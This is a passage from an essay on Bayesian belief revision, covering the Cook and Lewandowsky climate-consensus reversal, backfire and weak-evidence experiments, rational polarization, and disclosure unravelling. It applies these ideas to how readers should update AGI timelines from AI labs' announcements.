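0.2754 × 0.7650 + 0.7246 × 0.0432 = 0.24.

If it isn't, they expect one with probability

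0.2754 × 0.0112 + 0.7246 × 0.8384 = 0.61.

The likelihood ratio is 0.40, so learning of the consensus lowers their belief from 0.18 to 0.08. With the labels in the other order, it would fall to 0.07.

In the US table, a person reverses the update if their trust is below 0.51. This threshold is so high because untrustworthy scientists in the table almost always report the opposite of the truth. They are about nineteen times as likely to agree on human-caused warming if it is false as if it is true.

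For less extreme worldviews, the model gives the following results.

| W (US) | Belief in warming before | After | Trust before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Belief rises for people below about W = 0.69 and falls for people above it. (The other order of labels puts the turning point at 0.66.) The fall is small until W gets close to 1, so most of the dramatic reversal comes from extending the model to a range where the experiment had few participants.

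The values between 0 and 1 are also odd to interpret. Because W has only two states, the model treats a participant who scored 0.8 as having an 80% chance of being a strong free-market supporter, as if they were unsure of their own politics. Learning about the climate consensus then lowers that chance to 74%, but real participants presumably don't infer their own views on free markets from the share of climate scientists who agree.

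### Whether expected collusion explains the reversal

Cook and Lewandowsky emphasise one number in each table, the probability of a consensus if warming isn't human-caused and scientists are untrustworthy. It is 0.84 in the US and 0.48 in Australia. They take the high American figure to mean that people who reject human-caused warming and distrust scientists expect a consensus anyway, perhaps through collusion or groupthink. They think this expectation drives the reversal.

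Cook and Lewandowsky don't discuss what the same people expect untrustworthy scientists to do if warming *is* human-caused. Scientists who would fabricate a consensus without any evidence should also report one when the evidence supports it, though they might not need to collude in that case. Somebody who expects collusion should therefore give agreement a high probability whether or not warming is human-caused. The fitted American probability of agreement among untrustworthy scientists when warming is human-caused, however, is only 0.04 (or 0.01 with the other order of labels).

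The following results, which are not in the paper, come from changing one number at a time in the published US table and applying Bayes' rule again at W = 1, where belief starts at 0.18 and trust at 0.28.

| Change to the US table | Likelihood ratio | Belief in warming | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Untrustworthy scientists agree with probability 0.84 if H is true | 1.34 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
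| They agree with probability 0.94 if H is true, as in Australia | 1.46 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| They agree with probability 0.48 if H is false, as in Australia | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

If untrustworthy scientists would report a consensus with probability 0.84 in either case, belief in warming rises to 0.22. They are then a randomising source, and distrusting such a source can only produce discounting. A reversal would still occur if the low figure were higher than 0.04, as long as it stayed below about 0.55.

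The last two rows of the table use the Australian numbers. Using the Australian value for the figure that Cook and Lewandowsky emphasise weakens the reversal, but belief still falls. Using it for the figure they leave out turns the reversal into an ordinary update. The countries also differ far more on the omitted figure, 0.04 against 0.94, than on the emphasised one. To the extent that the fitted tables can explain why Americans reversed and Australians didn't, the main reason is that distrustful Americans expected scientists *not* to agree if warming was human-caused.

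Expected collusion explains the loss of trust. When untrustworthy scientists are equally likely to agree whether or not warming is human-caused, trust falls from 0.28 to 0.06, slightly further than with the original table. A person who thinks warming is probably not human-caused, and that only untrustworthy scientists would agree that it is, should trust scientists less after learning that they agree. But that person should also believe a little more strongly that warming is human-caused, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model.

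The low figure was already in the example Cook and Lewandowsky used to introduce the network, before they fitted it. In that example, untrustworthy scientists agree with probability 0.5 if warming is not human-caused and 0.1 if it is. At W = 1, belief falls from 0.10 to 0.04, but if the 0.1 were changed to 0.5, belief would rise to 0.12. Cook and Lewandowsky said they didn't expect the 0.1 to matter much, because people who believe in warming usually trust scientists. That is true of most people, but not of those whose behaviour the model has to explain. According to the US table, a person at W = 1 thinks there is a 72% chance that scientists are untrustworthy even if warming is human-caused.

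Cook and Lewandowsky compare their explanation with the one Jern and colleagues gave for Batson's study of religious believers. Like theirs, that explanation requires more than expecting a challenge, since the believer in the example thought challenges were *more* likely if her faith was true. If she had thought them equally likely either way, the story would not have changed her belief.

The same distinction applies to a reader who distrusts AI labs. Suppose this reader gives the fast path a probability of 0.20, trusts a lab at 0.28, and interprets its announcements the way people in the US table interpret the consensus. An announcement lowers their belief in the fast path to 0.09 and raises their median from 24.0 to 30.0 years. If they instead think an untrustworthy lab would announce a record with probability 0.84 on either path, the announcement raises their belief to 0.25 and lowers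 their median to 21.3 years.

### What could justify the low number

The best defence of the low number is that distrustful people may think climate scientists are reliably wrong rather than colluding. If they believe that these scientists have bad judgement, or a bias that leads them away from the truth, they might expect them to agree that warming is happening when it isn't, and to disagree when it is. Collins and colleagues concluded that people readily treat unreliable sources as worse than random, although their experiments left another explanation open. If belief in warming did fall among these Americans, this view of scientists could be why.

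However, this is a much stranger belief than expecting collusion. It implies that untrustworthy scientists would almost never unite behind good evidence for human-caused warming. A skeptic who thinks scientists exaggerate warming to win grants should expect the opposite, since those scientists would welcome good evidence. Cook and Lewandowsky's measure of trust, which they took from research on celebrity endorsements, doesn't show which of these beliefs participants held.

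Political bias is a more natural description of what many skeptics suspect, and it would lead them to discount the consensus. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* describes a network in which sources have a political leaning. In its two experiments, sources were more persuasive when their claims went against their leaning, which models based only on reliability, or on trust and expertise, don't predict. If skeptics think climate scientists lean towards claims of warming, a consensus on warming will change their beliefs little, while a failure to agree would change them far more. But the leaning gives them no reason to treat the consensus as evidence against warming.

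The other possibility that Cook and Lewandowsky mention is groupthink, in which scientists don't reach their views independently. If most of them copy a few leaders, the agreement of thousands may be worth little more than the word of those few. Young, Madsen and De-Wit (2025), in *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence*, propose that people's views can move apart when they disagree about who is thinking independently. *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* reports a pre-registered experiment in which this happened when two groups of sources gave conflicting testimony and participants disagreed about which group was more independent.

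The 97% message contains some conflicting evidence, since it implies that 3% of scientists don't endorse the consensus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American at W = 1 treats the 97% as one report with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the other 3% as three independent dissenters with a ratio of 0.5 each. The combined ratio is 0.375, which lowers belief in human-caused warming from 0.18 to 0.07. This would produce almost the same reversal as the fitted table, even if nobody thought that scientists invert the truth.

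This explanation is weak because most participants already believed there was far more dissent than the message reported. Those who hadn't seen the message thought, on average, that only 57% of climate scientists agreed. For someone who had counted the other 43% as independent critics, learning that there are only a few dissenters is evidence against the skeptical side. The explanation works only for people who had thought there was hardly any dissent, and they were probably rare among strong supporters of free markets.

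The low number may also have a statistical origin. The model was fitted to the perceived consensus of people who hadn't seen the message, as well as the beliefs of those who had. Americans in the first group put the consensus below 60% on average, while the fitted table predicts 65% at W = 0.5. Changing the low number from 0.04 to 0.84 would raise the prediction to 70%, further from the data. The search program could therefore have settled on a low number because many people underestimate how far scientists agree, even if no participant believed that untrustworthy scientists invert the truth.

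That points to a problem with E, which represents a participant's estimate of the percentage of scientists who agree before the message, but certainty that a consensus exists after it. Someone who estimates that 57% of scientists agree is not 57% confident of a 97% consensus, and might be quite sure that there isn't one. A table fitted to percentage estimates may therefore be a poor guide to how surprising the person would find a consensus.

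### How much the fit can show

The attention checks may also have made the US groups less comparable. Cook and Lewandowsky kept only participants who passed the checks, and they fitted the US network to 1,177 data points and the Australian one to 1,400. These totals make sense if each person who hadn't seen the consensus message supplied four values and each person who had seen it supplied three, because E was fixed at 1 for them. In that case, Australia had 200 people in each group, while the US had 202 who hadn't seen the message and 123 who had. If this inference from the totals is right, it suggests that the checks removed many more Americans who saw the message than Americans who didn't. People who skimmed or rejected the message may have been especially likely to fail, in which case the remaining groups would no longer be comparable, though it is hard to guess which way this would bias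 the result.

Other evidence from the time was mixed too. Cook and Lewandowsky acknowledge that van der Linden and colleagues (2015) had found a consensus message to be more effective among American conservatives than among liberals. They suggest that the 2015 result may differ from theirs because that study used party affiliation instead of free-market views, or because its message was shorter and had different imagery. They offer no explanation for the difference between the US and Australia in their own results.

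Fitting the model also can't show that participants reasoned the way it describes. A network of this shape can produce a reversal or an ordinary update, depending on its numbers, and the search program could choose whichever numbers best matched the answers. If some Americans had lowered their belief in warming out of irritation, the program could have represented this as a low probability that untrustworthy scientists would agree on the truth. Cook and Lewandowsky show that Bayes' rule permits such a reversal but leave open whether it is rational to expect a manufactured consensus.

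Researchers could test the collusion explanation more directly by asking distrustful people, before showing them the message, how likely climate scientists would be to agree on human-caused warming if it were real, and how likely if it were not. People who expect collusion should rate agreement as likely in both cases. Under this model, only people who rate agreement as clearly less likely if the warming is real have a reason to believe in it less when they learn that scientists agree.

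## Whether people reverse their updates in experiments

Cook and Lewandowsky's American result would be easier to believe if other experiments had also found reversals. Researchers have mostly looked for them with corrections. Participants read a news article in which a politician makes a false claim, and some also read a correction, which gives evidence that the claim is false. Anyone who believes the claim more after reading the correction has reversed the update, which political scientists call a backfire effect. Many political scientists once thought this was common, but large experiments have hardly ever found it.

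### Corrections of false claims

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) describes four experiments with mock news articles, some of which included a correction of a false claim. The corrections often failed to persuade people whose politics fitted the claim, and in several cases made them believe it more. The best-known case concerned Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read no correction agreed that Iraq had such weapons before the American invasion, compared with 64% of those who read one. But this comparison involved only 33 conservatives. The percentages fit 6 people out of 19 and 9 out of 14, so the gap would have vanished if five people had answered differently.

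Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale. They say a correction backfires only if people who read it along with the false claim believe the claim more than people who read the claim alone. This avoids the ambiguity in Collins and colleagues' experiments because both groups have seen somebody assert the claim. Poynter (2016) described an early version of their study, with 8,100 people and 36 topics. It found backfire only on Iraq's weapons again, and only with some wordings of the correction. If corrections had no effect, 36 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one apparent backfire by chance, though it is a striking coincidence that it occurred on the topic Nyhan and Reifler had made famous.

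By the following year the study had grown to more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and Wood and Porter (2017) reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* that no correction backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), liberals moved significantly towards the facts on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%, or about 43 of the 52. On the other nine or so, conservatives may have ignored the correction or discounted it too heavily for the effect to show.

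*The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017) repeated a later experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, on flu vaccines, and did not find the effect either. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Guess and Coppock gave people evidence against their political opinions in three survey experiments, one with a nationally representative sample. They found no backlash, even under conditions that should have encouraged it.

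In *The backfire effect after correcting misinformation is strongly associated with reliability* (2022), Swire-Thompson and colleagues suggest why the effect appears in some studies but not others. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 participants, people rated 21 false claims twice. Some read corrections in between, while others just rated the claims again. No claim backfired more with a correction than without one. Claims that people rated less consistently seemed to backfire more often, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between a claim's backfire rate and the reliability of its ratings.

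Random error alone can produce a lot of apparent backfire. Suppose a correction lowers everybody's belief by exactly 1 point on a 10-point scale, but each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. (These numbers are invented, like all others below that don't come from a named work.) About 32% of people will still give a higher rating after the correction than before. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, only 8% will. A study that counts people who moved the wrong way therefore needs a control group that received no new information.

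These experiments could still miss reversals, because they mostly compare group averages. Suppose 20% of conservatives move 5 points away from a correction and the other 80% move 5 points toward it. The average conservative moves 3 points toward it, and the correction appears to have worked. The models predict reversal only in people whose trust in the source is below some threshold, so sorting participants by trust is more informative than sorting them by party.

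### Consensus messages after 2016

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested two messages on 10,527 people recruited online in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. The first message described the scientific agreement that humans are causing climate change, and the second added that scientists agree it is a crisis. The first message corrected people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, but strengthened their beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations. It did not directly increase support for public action. The second message worked no better.

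The messages had more effect on people who distrusted climate scientists and on people on the political right. This agrees with what Cook and Lewandowsky found in Australia and conflicts with what they found in the US. The larger effect doesn't mean that distrustful people found the messages more convincing, because they had underestimated the consensus by more, and so had more to learn, and they had more room to change their minds about the climate. A skeptical person can discount a message more than a trusting person does and still move further. For example, a skeptical person who starts at 0.50 and assigns the message a likelihood ratio of 1.3 moves to 0.57, while a trusting person who starts at 0.95 and assigns it a ratio of 1.5 moves to 0.97.

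The trial doesn't rule out reversal in a small group, such as the strongest supporters of free markets in the US. It used convenience samples, and its average effects on belief were so small that a few people updating in the opposite direction would be hard to notice. But the message worked better on people with low trust, when it should have worked worse if low trust commonly caused reversal.

### Experiments that vary the source

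In all these experiments, participants brought their own opinions of the source. *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* comes closer to manipulating trust directly. Its 351 British participants read about politicians accused of scandals such as tax evasion or bullying. In each case, three commentators thought the politician was guilty and three thought otherwise, believing the politician innocent. The members of one trio had similar ideologies, backgrounds and sources of information, while those of the other differed widely in all three. Participants rated the chance of guilt from 0 to 100 before hearing any commentators and again after each trio.

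The diverse trio moved people 9.3 points towards its view on average, and the like-minded trio moved them 3.9 points, so people discounted the like-minded trio but did not update against it. After hearing both trios, people had moved towards the diverse trio's view, by 2.9 points when it argued for guilt and 8.0 points when it argued for innocence. Two people who disagreed about which trio was more independent would therefore move apart, as in Henderson and Gebharter's model, even though each found both trios somewhat persuasive.

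The same paper notes that attitudes have rarely polarized when other researchers repeated Lord and colleagues' death-penalty experiment. It suggests that people may polarize only if they already disagree about the sources, which those studies never measured.

Political opponents do seem to disagree in this way. Young and colleagues questioned 507 people in the UK and 300 in the US, and found that supporters of the main parties considered their own side more independent-minded than the other, by 0.87 standard deviations in the UK and 0.82 in the US. People who saw the largest difference had the most polarized beliefs, even after allowing for partisanship. But causation could run either way. Someone who hears a group repeat something implausible has reason to suspect that its members are copying each other's mistakes, so strong beliefs can lead people to consider the other side less independent.

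People also don't always use what they know about independence. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, showed participants a report by a fire investigator who blamed arson for a warehouse fire. When offered a second opinion, participants generally preferred an investigator who hadn't read the first report. Yet that investigator's report changed their beliefs no more than a report by an investigator who had read it. The design may partly explain this, since every participant saw both of these reports and had to imagine having seen only one.

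None of these experiments gave participants an inverting source, so they show only that people discount sources they have reason to think are weak. Collins and colleagues' cough and oven scenarios are still the closest thing to evidence that people readily treat a source as inverting.

### Why people diverge less than the models allow

In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the diagnosis experiment of Jern and colleagues with 314 Americans. When Bayes' rule required more certainty, 45% of people became more certain, against 31% in the control condition, but the average size of the change was almost the same in both. When it required less certainty, 53% became less certain, against 28% in the control condition, and the average change was much larger than in the control condition. People were therefore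 better at giving up certainty than at gaining it from conflicting evidence.

Gelpí and colleagues compared these answers with several computer models of reasoning. In the model that fit best, a person considers only two of the four diseases at a time. Someone who reasons this way sometimes changes their mind too much, but on average too little. Gelpí and colleagues think this could help explain why experiments so rarely produce polarization or backfire effects.

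People who consider only two explanations could also reverse an update contrary to Bayes' rule. Suppose a reader gives the fast path a probability of 0.20 and thinks a lab is as likely to be honest as dishonest. An honest lab announces a record with probability 0.4 on the fast path and 0.2 on the slow path. A dishonest lab is a promoting source that announces one with probability 0.9 on either path. A reader who considers all four combinations of path and lab should raise their belief in the fast path to 0.23 after an announcement.

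Suppose the reader considers only the two combinations that seem to fit together best, an honest lab on the fast path and a dishonest lab on the slow path. Their belief in the fast path falls to 0.10, but they have overlooked that a dishonest lab would also announce a record on the fast path. A reader who makes this mistake may feel that they are seeing through the lab's publicity. Cook and Lewandowsky's explanation of expected collusion makes the same omission.

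### Separating motives from judgments of credibility

Many psychologists explain resistance to evidence by motivated reasoning, in which people reject information because they dislike its conclusion. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2019) argues that most of the evidence for this is equally consistent with people trying to form accurate beliefs but disagreeing about which evidence is credible.

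Suppose two people start at 0.30 and both rise to 0.32 after hearing about a scientific consensus. One sincerely thinks the report is weak, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. The other would have given the report a ratio of 3 if it had supported their party, but finds reasons to give it 1.1 instead. Measuring their beliefs before and after can't distinguish them. Asking them afterwards how much they trust the scientists won't either, because Bayesians should also trust a source less after it says something they find implausible.

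To tell them apart, researchers can measure priors and trust before participants learn what the source has said, or change the motive while keeping the evidence the same. Gelpí and colleagues did the latter in their second experiment, with 1,206 people. Participants read about a problem in their home state, such as acid in the lakes, and tried to work out its cause from conflicting tests. Some also read that one possible cause would raise their own taxes by 5%. This group rated the problem as more relevant to them, but the tax had no significant effect on how they changed their minds. However, an imaginary tax is a weak motive compared with party loyalty.

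In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) tested whether motivated reasoning helps explain widespread denial of human-caused climate change. They surveyed 4,000 US adults, using a design the journal had reviewed in advance, and found no evidence for this explanation.

Another test is to vary how much people think. If people use reasoning to defend their party, then more reasoning should drive the parties further apart. Bago, Rand and Pennycook, in *Reasoning about climate change*, asked Americans how far they agreed with arguments for and against human-caused warming. Some had unlimited time, while others had 28 seconds and had to keep something else in memory. The researchers also asked separately about party and existing beliefs on climate change. Party and belief correlated at only 0.34 and 0.44 in the two studies, and most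 of the Republicans believed that humans were changing the climate.

When people had more time to think, their ratings of the arguments depended more on what they already believed about the climate. After Bago and colleagues controlled for those beliefs, extra thinking did not increase the influence of party. A Bayesian would show the same pattern when unsure how reliable an argument's source is. But the experiment did not measure whether participants' beliefs about the climate changed afterwards, so it is better evidence against party loyalty as an explanation than for Bayes' rule.

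A reversal could also be a mistake. People who know that a source exaggerates may correct for it too much, treating a report with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 as if the ratio were 0.9. Researchers couldn't tell this from a justified reversal unless they had asked beforehand what the person expected the source to say if the claim were true and if it were false.

### Changes of opinion that people can predict

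Kevin Dorst's *Rational Polarization* argues that standard Bayesian models fail for a different reason. People can often expect their own beliefs to move in a particular direction, which Bayes' rule doesn't allow, as the earlier example with Alice and the death penalty showed. For example, in 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no opinion on whether there is a genuine distinction between statements that are true because of their meaning and those that are true because of the facts. Most students at Oxford believed in the distinction and most at Harvard didn't. Once Cohen had chosen Oxford, he could therefore predict that he would come to believe in the distinction, even though his choice gave him no evidence about it.

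Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* makes the argument more precise with the example of Nathan, who has no political opinions yet. Nathan gives a probability of 0.5 to abortion being wrong and 0.5 to guns increasing safety. He sees no connection between the two claims, so he gives 0.5 to their being either both true or both false. But he knows that most people who take up politics end up accepting both claims or rejecting both. Suppose he sees a 40% chance of becoming at least 70% confident that both are true, and a 40% chance of becoming at least 70% confident that both are false. His expected future confidence that the claims are either both true or both false is then at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A standard Bayesian's expected future confidence must equal his current confidence, which for Nathan is 0.5.

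One reply is that Nathan should have seen a connection between the claims. If Republicans are right about abortion, they may be more reliable in general and so more likely to be right about guns. Dorst answers with a general proof that applies whatever connection Nathan sees, as long as he doesn't expect the claims to seem less positively correlated later. This assumption fails in the case the reply describes, though Dorst considers it obviously correct.

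Suppose Nathan thinks there is an even chance that Republicans are the more reliable side. Two claims, one about guns and one about abortion, each have probability 0.8 if they are and 0.2 if they aren't, and nothing else connects the claims. He then gives 0.68 to the claims being both true or both false. Once he finds out which side is reliable, he will move to 0.8 on both claims or to 0.2 on both, but he will still give 0.68 to their being both true or both false. The claims were correlated only because he was unsure whom to trust, so the correlation disappears once he finds out. His opinions on guns and abortion will move together, as Dorst says they do in real life, without breaking Bayes' rule.

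The proof therefore doesn't rule out models in which people sort themselves politically by deciding whom to trust. Dorst's first argument still applies to anyone who starts out treating the issues as unrelated, and many people probably do. A reader objected separately, in a comment under the post, that college may not make people liberal and that liberals may instead choose to go to college. This weakens examples in which students adopt the views of those around them. Dorst agreed with much of the comment and replied that standard models leave out people's control over how they process information.

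Dorst doesn't conclude that people who polarize are irrational. He rejects the assumption that a rational person always knows what their evidence supports. In one of his examples, people have to decide whether some letters with a gap can be completed to make a word. Suppose someone starts out with a credence of 0.5 that they can, and would find a completion half the time if there were one. If they find one, they become certain. If they don't, a standard Bayesian would drop to 0.33, which makes the probability-weighted average of the two results 0.5. Dorst thinks a person who finds nothing could reasonably wonder whether they have missed something and stay closer to 0.5. If they drop only to 0.45, the average is 0.59, so they can expect to become more confident that there is a completion.

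Looking for the word still makes people's beliefs more accurate, lowering their average squared error from 0.25 to 0.18. A standard Bayesian would reduce it to 0.17, so someone who knew exactly how good they were at such puzzles would have no reason to stop at 0.45. Dorst's account depends on people not knowing how good they are, which is plausible for word puzzles and even more so for political arguments.

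*Rational Polarization* applies the same idea to people who find flaws more easily in arguments they disagree with. Over many arguments, they can drift further towards their original view, and they could have predicted this. A skeptic of AI progress could therefore become steadily more skeptical even if no single announcement counts against the fast path. Finding a flaw in a lab's claim normally just removes the support the claim would have given.

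## What the decision to announce and the missing evidence reveal

Even a reader who fully trusts a lab's claim may think AGI is further away after reading it, because they expected the lab to have something better. The reader compares what the lab said with what it would probably have said if progress were fast, and treats the shortfall as evidence of slower progress.

### Faint praise

A maths teacher who recommends a pupil for a university mathematics course by saying only that he is polite and punctual will probably harm his chances. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, explain that readers infer the pupil is not good at maths, because the teacher would have said so if he were.

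Logicians call this an argument from ignorance. Textbooks often class it as a fallacy, but it works well when the source would have mentioned the fact if it were true. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) gives the example of a railway timetable. If Oxford isn't listed as a stop, passengers can infer that the train doesn't stop there.

Harris and colleagues fit this into Bayes' rule by letting a source say yes, no or nothing on any question. Silence then has its own likelihood ratio, and they predict faint praise effects wherever that ratio is below 1. Strictly, the praise is evidence too, so belief falls only if its likelihood ratio multiplied by the silence's is below 1.

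Suppose the teacher would mention a talent for maths with probability 0.8 if the pupil had it. If he didn't, the teacher would say so with probability 0.1 and otherwise say nothing about maths. (These numbers are invented, as are all those below that don't come from a named work.) The likelihood ratio for silence is then 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Even if the remark about punctuality is slight evidence of talent, with a ratio of 1.1, a reader who starts at 0.58 should drop to 0.25. A tutor who hardly knows the pupil would say nothing about his maths with probability 0.95 if he were talented and 0.98 if he weren't, so the same remark from the tutor should raise the reader's belief from 0.58 to 0.60.

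Harris and colleagues tested this on 95 undergraduates at Cardiff University. The students read a fictional university application from James Driver and rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place to study maths. About a third then read a reference from his maths teacher, which said only that James was punctual and tried to look smart. Another third read the same remark from a personal tutor who met him once a term. The rest read a reference in which the teacher praised James's mathematical ability at length before adding the remark.

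The teacher's remark lowered ratings when it appeared alone and raised them when it followed the strong praise. The tutor's remark had no reliable effect, although the difference between tutor and teacher was significant only on a one-tailed test. So the same praise can lower ratings more when it comes from a better-informed source.

Participants also estimated how likely the referee was to mention or leave out James's maths ability if he was good at maths and if he wasn't. Ratings calculated from these estimates correlated with the participants' actual ratings at 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Of the 62 people who read only the weak remark and gave estimates, 58 thought silence was more likely if James was bad at maths. They included nearly everyone who read the tutor's version, though ratings for that version didn't reliably fall. Participants gave these estimates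 after their ratings, so some may have chosen estimates that justified their ratings. The experiment supports the idea that people notice what an informed source leaves out, but gives less support to the exact formula.

### The stronger evidence that a speaker would have shown

*When good evidence goes bad* (Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, 2011) reports a similar pattern in cases where nobody was obviously trying to persuade. It describes five experiments on the "weak evidence effect". In one example (Brown University, 2011), participants estimated how likely it was that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some first read that the Senate had passed a bill with a $250 tax credit for buying such a car. They gave lower estimates than people who hadn't read about the bill, although other participants judged the bill to be evidence *for* wider adoption.

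In another experiment, which Scharfenberg (2011) describes in *The "Weak Evidence Effect"*, 98 people answered questions roughly a month before the 2010 midterm elections. Some read that a newspaper had endorsed a Republican candidate in one close race. Everyone then chose between $10 for certain and $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives. Those who had read about the endorsement were less likely to bet on the Republicans.

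Fernbach and colleagues think people focus on the cause they are told about and forget the others. Suppose rapid AI progress could come from either of two independent breakthroughs, each with a probability of 0.3, so that the chance of at least one is 0.51. News that raises the first probability to 0.4 should raise the chance of at least one to 0.58. A reader who thinks only about the breakthrough in the news will answer 0.4 and conclude that rapid progress has become less likely, which is a mistake whatever the reader believes about the source.

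A more charitable explanation is that people treat weak evidence like faint praise and infer that nothing stronger exists. Fernbach and colleagues' abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, says their second experiment ruled this out. A commenter under the post objects that the inference is often sound, because people usually give their best evidence for a claim. Another points out that a $250 credit suggests only token support in Congress, which would make the bill bad news in itself.

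In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) tested whether the effect depends on what people expect from the speaker. They invented a game, the Stick Contest, in which a judge decides whether five hidden sticks, each 1 to 9 inches long, average more than 5 inches. A contestant who can see all five shows the judge one, and wins if the judge says "longer" or, in another version, "shorter".

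Suppose the contestant shows a stick that the judge is sure is 6 inches long, and every length was equally likely beforehand. If the contestant picked it at random, the probability that the five sticks' average length is above 5 inches rises from 0.50 to 0.58. If the contestant always shows the longest stick, the other four must be shorter than 6 inches, and the probability falls to 0.04. Under the same rule, a 7-inch stick would lower it from 0.50 to 0.29.

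Barnett and colleagues' model covers the range between these extremes. A contestant's chance of showing a particular stick is proportional to b^β, where b is the belief the stick would produce in a judge who takes it at face value. When β is 0, the contestant chooses at random, and when β is very large, the contestant always shows the strongest evidence.

Before judging, the 723 participants predicted which of five example sticks each contestant would show, and 485 of them expected the strongest. After seeing weak evidence, these 485 gave an average rating of 34.7 on a scale where 50 meant undecided and higher numbers favoured the contestant's side. The other 238 averaged 50.1. So weak evidence backfired only among people who expected the contestant to show the best evidence available.

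The fitted value of β was about 2.3. If all lengths are equally likely, a contestant with that value who has both a 9-inch and a 6-inch stick is about twice as likely to show the 9-inch one. This is a much weaker preference than always showing the longest, which may be why ratings fell less far than in the extreme case. Barnett and colleagues' model also predicted the answers better than models that ignore the speaker's motives, but its lead was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The researchers didn't vary people's expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the game.

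People probably make both the mistake and the sound inference. A reader disappointed by an announcement can check which they are making by imagining that they had found the same result in a randomly chosen internal report. If the result would still lower their belief in the fast path, the reason can't be that it is the lab's best evidence.

### Why silence is bad news

In the Stick Contest, the contestant has to show something, whereas a lab can stay silent. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out that people should assume the worst when a source stays silent, if it can prove what it knows at no cost and can't lie about it.

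Suppose ten labs score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 on the same benchmark. Each can publish its true score or keep quiet, and each wants readers to think its score is as high as possible.

1. If every lab kept quiet, readers would assume that each had the average score, 55. The five labs with 60 or more would do better by publishing.
2. The silent labs now have scores from 10 to 50, so readers assume 30. The labs with 40 and 50 publish.
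3. Readers now assume that a silent lab has 20, so the lab with 30 publishes.
4. Readers assume 15, and the lab with 20 publishes.

Only the lab that scored 10 gains nothing by publishing, so readers can infer its score even if it stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling. It works even if no lab values openness, because each of the others publishes to avoid being mistaken for a lab with a lower score.

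If publishing harmed each lab as much as losing 12 points, unravelling would stop when only the labs with 10, 20 and 30 were still silent, and readers should assume that a silent lab had scored 20, the average of the three. Unravelling also stops early if readers don't know whether a lab has a score to publish. A real lab that says nothing about a benchmark may never have run it, or may be keeping a good result from competitors, so its silence is weaker evidence than in the theory.

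Even in the laboratory, people don't infer as much from silence as they should. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about the silence, at least without repeated feedback. Senders who withheld information had mostly guessed this correctly, and they withheld more when they expected less skepticism. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, argues that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

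This looks inconsistent with the Stick Contest, where most people seemed to infer a lot from the evidence they weren't shown. People may wonder why a contestant didn't show a longer stick when they see a short one, but not think to ask when they see nothing. If so, a lab with a mediocre result may do better by not announcing it, and skeptics will react more strongly to disappointing announcements than to months without any.

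### A moderate result on two paths

The same reasoning applies to a lab's announcement when results vary in strength. Suppose a lab's best result of the year is either a breakthrough, a moderate result or a weak one, with the probabilities below. The reader gives the fast path a probability of 0.40, which puts their median at 14.2 years. They trust the lab to describe its best result accurately.

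| Best result | Probability on the fast path | Probability on the slow path | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the fast path afterwards | Median afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.82 | 5.8 years |
| Moderate | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 25.1 years |
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 25.1 years |

A moderate result adds almost 11 years to the reader's median, because the lab would probably have had something better on the fast path. This is true even though the result is real progress and the lab may well present it as good news. A weak result would have the same effect, since both results are three times as likely on the slow path as on the fast path.

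A reader's possible updates must average out to no change, so anyone who thinks the two paths produce different results must regard at least one possible result as bad news. Two trusting readers then disagree about the point at which a result becomes bad news. A reader who expected moderate results 60% of the time on both paths would not change their forecast after seeing a moderate result.

The example also assumes that the lab announces its best result. If it might keep a breakthrough for later, for safety or commercial reasons, a moderate announcement is weaker evidence of what it has. Suppose a lab with a breakthrough holds it back 30% of the time and announces a moderate result instead. The moderate announcement then has probability 0.41 on the fast path and 0.63 on the slow path, and the reader's belief falls to 0.30 instead of 0.18. If labs held back two-thirds of their breakthroughs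 in this way, a moderate announcement would not change the reader's belief.

### A breakthrough that nobody has checked

A lab that knows how readers react to moderate results has a reason to call them breakthroughs. Suppose the reader suspects this and expects a real breakthrough to come with an independent check. When the lab announces a breakthrough without one, the reader concludes the result is only moderate and lowers their belief from 0.40 to 0.18, just as if the lab had called it moderate.

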